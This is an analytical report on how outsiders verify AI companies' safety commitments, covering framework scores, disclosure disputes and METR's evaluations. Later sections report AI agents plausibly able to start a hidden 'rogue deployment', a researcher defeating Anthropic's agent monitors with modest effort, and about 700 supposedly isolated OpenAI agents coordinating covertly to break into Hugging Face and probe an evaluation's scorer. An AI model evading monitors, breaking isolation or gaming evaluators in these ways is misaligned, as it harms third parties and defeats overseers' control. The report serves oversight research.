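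Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 per cent, but that average is inflated because half of them made no models that produce either and got full marks automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

### Silence scored as failure

A zero in this study means only that the researchers did not find adequate evidence that a company had kept its promise. On security, three questions about each of 16 companies give 48 possible points, and the researchers found evidence for eight, assuming Palantir scored zero. If the companies' statements were true, they had kept at least 17 per cent of this commitment, as the study measured it. Because the other 40 scores were zeros, the real figure could be anywhere from 17 to 100 per cent.

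Wang and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, but note that at least one company met each of the three security questions, so the others could probably disclose more. Scoring silence as zero also gives companies a reason to publish because, unlike the companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model, they gain nothing by keeping quiet. The scores are therefore a fair measure of disclosure, but a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise.

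Scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never said how much companies had to do.

### Frameworks compared with practice in aviation and nuclear power

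In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what companies had promised, not whether they had kept those promises. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100 per cent, with less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

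Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and Cohere, in last place, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each question would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve substantially by copying one another.

The results on independent oversight matter most for outside monitoring. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, because none of the companies promised it. G42 scored 90 per cent on outside audits, and its framework came third overall. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write that framework.

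These scores measure what a company's document says, so a company with good private practices scores badly if its document is thin, and one that promises a great deal scores well even if it does little. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything dangerous.

### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators, including testing for dangerous capabilities, military contracts and lawsuits over suicides. It also surveyed all nine companies, and five replied. Seven academics and policy specialists then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator.

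Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score is 0.02 points below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

Asking the companies questions produced some information that a reader of their websites might miss. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. But the institute can't check the answers. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, and it had to assume this was true.

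The institute's own opinions also affect the grades. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that disagrees with the ban could therefore lose marks even if it has kept all its promises.

### Why the same company gets different marks

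| Company | White House commitments, evidence to 2024 | Content of framework, 2025 | Safety Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

Anthropic scores well in one column and poorly in the next mainly because the standards differ. The White House study scored companies on whether they had taken some identifiable step, while SaferAI compared their frameworks with what a nuclear operator might have to write. The companies' ranking also changes. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the content of its framework, because Meta described specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe and Google used more phrases like "if deemed necessary". Google is well ahead of Meta in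 the Index, which also counts research and testing.

Small gaps in these tables mean very little. In the White House study, only one point separated OpenAI from Anthropic, and the two markers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, nearly a quarter. Weighting can also change the order. Google ranks above Microsoft if every question counts equally, but falls behind it, by 72 per cent to 74, if every commitment counts equally. The gap between OpenAI and Apple, 21 marks out of 30, is large enough to matter.

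Missing information can affect a company's ranking as much as bad conduct. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the 2026 Index, after leaving the survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition. It is hard to tell how much of the fall this explains, because reviewers also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of minors. In the previous edition, five of eight companies answered the survey, according to Fortune (2025).

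The ratings are also not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. When both rank Anthropic's framework first, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be.

### Missing and late frameworks after Seoul

Accusations of specific breaches avoid the problem of weighting, because each concerns one promise. The companies that signed at Seoul had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six that had still not done so when they wrote: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed, but they appear neither in that list nor among the 12 companies with frameworks, so even counting frameworks requires a judgment about which documents qualify.

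By June 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. Z.ai answered the Index survey, and Mistral did not. The only visible consequence was a poor grade for safety frameworks, which had little to do with the broken promise. Mistral got the same F as DeepSeek, and Z.ai got the same D- as Alibaba, although neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed.

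xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. It said it would finish the framework within three months, but published the final version in August 2025. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. In July, between the two, xAI released Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and xAI released it without a model card (a public report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) despite having promised to share its evaluation results. A card followed in August. xAI could answer that thresholds in a draft bound nobody, which is true, though it makes the draft a poor way of meeting the deadline.

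### The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute concerned a three-week period. In the White House commitments, the company had promised to publish reports on significant new public releases, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Subscribers got access first, and within a week anyone could use the model for free.

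Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one later that month. Critics complained that the first card included too little about tests for dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, one of which was to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google said it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

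The dispute is over whether "public release" includes a model that the company calls experimental, not over the dates. Google's reading that it does not is weak, because a safety report is meant to inform people about a model they can use, and millions could use this one. But the promise did not define "public release" or set a number of days, and Google faced no penalty.

The case also shows how quickly a score can go out of date. In the White House study, Google earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, but the study's evidence ended three months before this release.

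### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In 2025, OpenAI sent a legal demand for documents to the Midas Project, a small American watchdog. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI in February 2026 was potentially more serious than an earlier one would have been, because by then a breach of OpenAI's framework could also violate California's SB 53.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model raised unprecedented cybersecurity risks. OpenAI treated it as High in the cybersecurity category as a precaution. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project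 said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported that, according to the company, the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

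The Midas Project reads the rule as requiring the safeguards for any model with a High rating, and if that is right, the public documents come close to proving a breach. OpenAI says the requirement also depends on how autonomous the model was, which outsiders could not establish from those documents. OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule all along, but it published the clarification with the model that the broader rule would have covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was explaining its original intent or excusing that model from the safeguards.

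The complaint has so far led to an admission about wording but, as far as is publicly known, California has not penalised OpenAI. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, so The Midas Project could publicise its case but not obtain a penalty itself. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

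### Anthropic's new promise about pausing

A company can also change a promise before anyone accuses it of a breach. Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month.

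Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that a single company couldn't achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards. The new version requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

A reviewer for the Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause, and that some of these pledges now depended on competitors' actions. If every developer may relax its pledge when a rival does, one company's lapse can release all the others from theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary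 system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals catch up in a few months. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company. The same reviewers still gave its framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies, partly because it provides for outside reviews. The new framework may therefore give outsiders more information about risk but less reason to expect that Anthropic will pause.

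Conduct that broke the policy in January could comply with it in March. The new condition is also harder to check from outside, because it depends on how Anthropic judges its own lead. SaferAI's score of 34 per cent applies to version 2.2, not to the policy now in force. With a fixed list of criteria, researchers can at least score the new text and show what changed. Without such a list, or a log in which the company explains each change, readers can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

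### What published documents can settle

Outsiders can establish whether a document exists and when it appeared if someone keeps dated copies. Mistral can't plausibly claim to have published a framework, and Google can't plausibly claim to have published its model card in March. Outsiders can also compare two documents, which is how they know that xAI's thresholds disappeared. It is harder to tell whether two documents contradict each other when a clause has more than one reasonable reading, as OpenAI's did.

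Public evidence can't establish whether a company ran a test the way it described or whether a safeguard worked. In the White House study, a company earns a point for publishing a statement that only a few employees can reach a model's weights, but many more people might have access. Scorers can't solve this problem by using sources carefully, because the company wrote all of them.

Making promises legally binding does not by itself fix this. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the California law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If that is right, groups like The Midas Project are most useful for giving officials a documented reason to demand records that the groups themselves can't see.

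## What reviewers admitted into AI companies saw and found

Outsiders reading OpenAI's documents couldn't determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, because the answer depended partly on internal company information. A reviewer with inside access may be able to answer such questions. Most of the published evidence on what such reviewers find comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models.

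METR needs a developer's consent to see an unreleased model or the records behind a released one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download and test.

### Checking a company's own argument

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. METR also had some evidence of its own from an automated review of the model's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But the checklist could only reassure people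 who already expected OpenAI to answer honestly.

Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn. The company had concluded in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted and redacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. It also answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

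When outsiders review a company's report, the company has chosen which questions it covers. The reviewers can find weak steps in the argument, but are less likely to notice a danger that the company left out. In its next progress report, METR (2025) said it would assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

In early 2026 METR also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but disputed several of the supporting claims. Anthropic revised the report during the review and sent METR a new, unpublished version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and promised an updated review if the published text changed in ways that affected its opinion. This precaution is sensible because a company could otherwise obtain an endorsement and then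 edit the document.

### Four companies in one month

METR tried the broader approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. The agents lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring, though METR expected this to change substantially within months.

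A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reported that the researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Outsiders could not have learned either finding from Anthropic's published documents.

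The agreements gave METR more control over publication. Companies had previously required it to submit certain reports for approval, but none of the four could veto this one. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Each company could still remove non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

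A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Four companies finished the exercise, but readers can't know whether any others started it and dropped out. Even if none did, the option gave METR a reason to be gentle, because a company that was pressed too hard might have withdrawn.

METR wrote that it relied on good relationships with the companies and had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice, but a customer or regulator choosing between companies would want the comparisons.

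### The Hugging Face investigation and Claude Opus 5.5

METR's next major investigation examined the break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Featured Research* page lists the investigation, published on 26 August, as a partnership.

METR found that about 1,200 agents supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

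Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems, but investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to establish why the agents were there. The investigation therefore needed OpenAI's cooperation, and readers can't easily check it without METR's prompts and code. Knowing why the agents attacked also doesn't show whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was another partnership. METR published the evaluation on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, and said that it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with its own policy. The evaluation is therefore not proof that Anthropic kept its promises, even if every test result in it is accurate.

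### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, about AI that speeds up AI research, is easier to check than most because it includes a number. A company that hands much of its research to its models may get the next model sooner, and that model may speed up the work further, leaving less time to check each model for safety.

The policy calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions:

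- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly the result of AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development by the time it reaches this threshold.

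In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI automated it fully.

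Anthropic had based that section largely on non-public evidence, including internal tests and its own monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. But METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

Anthropic's next risk report came in August and covered its models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company found AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible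 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read both versions and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

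Anthropic's public wording was defensible if it honestly believed the true figure was below two. Leaving out that the figure might well be above two was a more serious fault, because an early warning is meant to prompt action before anyone is certain. But the company also volunteered a good deal of information. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, credited it in *Anthropic Risk Report* with disclosing new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to reveal.

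### How METR measured the acceleration

METR published a second paper on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow progress down.

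Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which draws on METR's account. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

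The main published measurement of acceleration uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate depends considerably on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), published on a little-known news site, reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

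Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look steeper than it was, which would be a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, which would be a reason to keep the estimate.

Anthropic's own estimate, published in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR reached a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three of those models between July and October.

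The number changes only modestly, but the change affects how to interpret the trend. Based on public models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to sustain. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which slightly weakens any suspicion that its expectations shaped the finding.

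### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

| Who judged | What they judged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in public | Models as of 15 July | Faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic, in the private version | The same models | Just under 2, plausibly over |
| METR | The same models | Early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| METR | Progress as of October | About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |
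| Anthropic, in its stock market filing | Its position that autumn | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Cotra | METR's report and the policy | Threshold already crossed |

Cotra was giving her own opinion. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

These judgements differ less than they seem to, because a twofold acceleration is plausible under every estimate except Anthropic's public one. The disagreement is partly about the policy's wording, starting with what counts as the old rate. Anthropic promised to compare current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's headline figure compares it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate were a hypothetical 20 per cent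 above METR's baseline, an acceleration factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

The second condition is less precise. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Suppose the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9. AI then accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, and would have raised the rate only to 1.72 by itself. For AI alone to double the rate, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast:

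1 + (1 ÷ 0.8) = 2.25

By Cotra's summary, though, the rate of progress must have doubled and AI must plausibly be the reason, but Anthropic doesn't have to show that AI alone doubled it. The second condition seems fairly clearly met, since 80 per cent of the increase came from AI. Whether the rate doubled remains uncertain, because the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two and its margin of error extends well to either side.

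The index also measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. A model could improve quickly at well-specified programming problems but more slowly at deciding which experiments are worth running. So METR's conclusion that Anthropic had "plausibly" crossed the threshold in July seems about right, and the case was stronger by October.

### An outsider's check on the figure

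Cotra tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Let s be the yearly growth from methods and c the growth from compute. If c stays the same while the total doubles, growth from methods must rise to:

2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

This is 2 + c/s times its old value. If compute had contributed 50% to 100% as much as methods, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is Cotra's estimate.

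Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, improving methods three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to roughly 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to her estimate.

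The match only weakly supports METR's finding. Cotra started from METR's doubling, so her calculation can't confirm it independently. The polls were casual votes on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People also tend to misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a company may not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

### What Anthropic removed

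METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of its reasoning about how far AI had caused the acceleration and what might slow it down.

Under the terms in METR's paper, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a narrower power than the right to redact anything that some commentators described. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended significantly on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

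Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

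This argument has some force, because if a particular way of using AI agents has doubled the pace of research, a detailed description could help every competitor. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything of commercial value, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The company itself decided what to remove, and readers can't tell which removals protected the public and which protected the company's lead.

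METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also had some internal disagreements. The need to trust METR matters more here than it would with a simple factual question, because a summary of its conclusion is a poor substitute for evidence that careful reviewers disagree about.

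A second group of reviewers could read the unredacted report and publish its own opinion, much as Redwood Research proposes for risk reports. Anthropic would have to trust one more group with its secrets, but competitors wouldn't learn them. thezvi thinks Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

McCandlish also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its progress, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report could settle what the company thinks about the threshold, but it would be another self-assessment.

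### Terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's terms improved in some respects between May and November, but not in all. In the four-company exercise reported in May, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, and any company could leave without explanation. METR also stated that, apart from explicit exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In the November assessment, it prominently told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, but these redactions were far more important than those in May.

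In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. McCandlish said METR's November assessment had begun well before this and was separate from it. The restrictions on that assessment therefore don't show what an embedded evaluator at Anthropic will be allowed to see or publish.

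OpenAI's November pilot with METR and three other organisations partly fulfils Altman's pledge. But it is a first phase, and accepting the evaluators' findings will be harder than announcing who they are. A fair test of the pledge would be whether an evaluator can pursue a question that OpenAI would rather avoid, speak to staff whom managers did not select, and publish an unwelcome conclusion.

METR's recommendations suggest what those questions might be. METR wants evaluators to examine a developer's internal incidents, whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour in its models, and whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. The answers may embarrass a company more than measurements of the pace of its research would.

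METR needs both companies' continued cooperation to do its work, while either company could invite another evaluator instead. Having several evaluators may help if they compare terms and all refuse the worst ones. It could also make things worse, because a company could replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one, much as factories in Gujarat shopped around for auditors.

### What needed access, and what rested on trust

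METR could not have made several of its findings without access to the companies. Access let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which exposed the most important omission in the August report. METR also needed access to include unreleased models in its estimate, test Anthropic's monitoring software, and explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Other findings depended less on access. Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7 had already given outsiders reason to think that progress had sped up. Outsiders could also test the released models themselves, and for those models access mainly gave METR a longer and more detailed record.

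Even with access, METR had to rely on the companies' good faith, more in some reviews than in others. In the four-company exercise, METR ran its own tests on the models that companies shared, so it didn't have to take their word for what those models could do, but it had to trust that they were the most capable ones. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores and compute figures, and its two leading specialists on the subject helped with the analysis. METR could look for inconsistencies, but a company determined to mislead it could have left out an inconvenient model or record. The higher audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to catch this kind of concealment.

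There is no particular sign that Anthropic did so. The conclusion was uncomfortable for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and McCandlish agreed with much of it. But Anthropic is about to sell shares and may not mind investors hearing that its products are improving twice as fast, so its agreement with METR's conclusion is less reassuring than it would be if it brought no commercial benefit.

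On 30 November, Amodei made two more promises that will be hard to check from outside. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

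An embedded evaluator could answer much of the first objection by comparing planning documents written before the announcement with records of when the computers started running. The 14-day rule would be harder to verify. The evaluator could see from logs that staff used a new model on the third day, but would still have to judge whether they were using it to make the next model safer or more capable, and the same experiment may do both.

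## Private and government evaluators of AI compared in staff, money and powers

Governments also test frontier models, but most of their evaluators, like METR, need the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency, NIST. Neither can order a company to hand over a model, but the EU AI Office can because it enforces the EU's AI Act.

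Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman thought independent groups might press harder than states because they face fewer political pressures. Sea Shepherd could chase the ship Thunder without its owner's cooperation, but an AI evaluator usually has to ask the company for the model, the records and permission to publish its findings.

| Evaluator | Staff and money | Access | Publication | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
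| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time staff, funded mainly by donations | By consent | Companies can remove confidential information | None |
| Apollo Research | Six people at OpenAI for four months | By consent | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information | None |
| SecureBio | A nonprofit specialising in biology | By consent | Discloses the conditions of its tests | None |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic pays for its work | By consent | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | None |
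| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | By consent | Publishes some results | None |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 federal budget | By consent | Publishes some results | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | By law | Must protect trade secrets | Fines |

Private evaluators are still negotiating their freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones, presumably including Faculty. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

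According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Government reviews are not necessarily more open than private ones. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order supported by a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and his administration kept the framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish it. CAISI has aims besides measurement. NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international talks on AI evaluation, so another country might hesitate to accept its verdict on an American model.

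### METR's refusal of payment

METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Most of its funding comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. UK AISI also donates, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office. This government money doesn't create a conflict of interest, because METR assesses companies rather than governments.

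In late 2025 METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of research, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even in 2024, METR raised more than Congress allowed for the US government's institute.

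METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot. In March 2026 someone stole one of METR's access keys and used about $600,000 worth of public models in three weeks, according to METR (2026). METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing and partly because it wasn't paying. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

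METR could probably now pay for much of its use of public models. But its more important reason to be lenient with AI companies is that it needs their permission to test unreleased models, and donations can't buy that permission.

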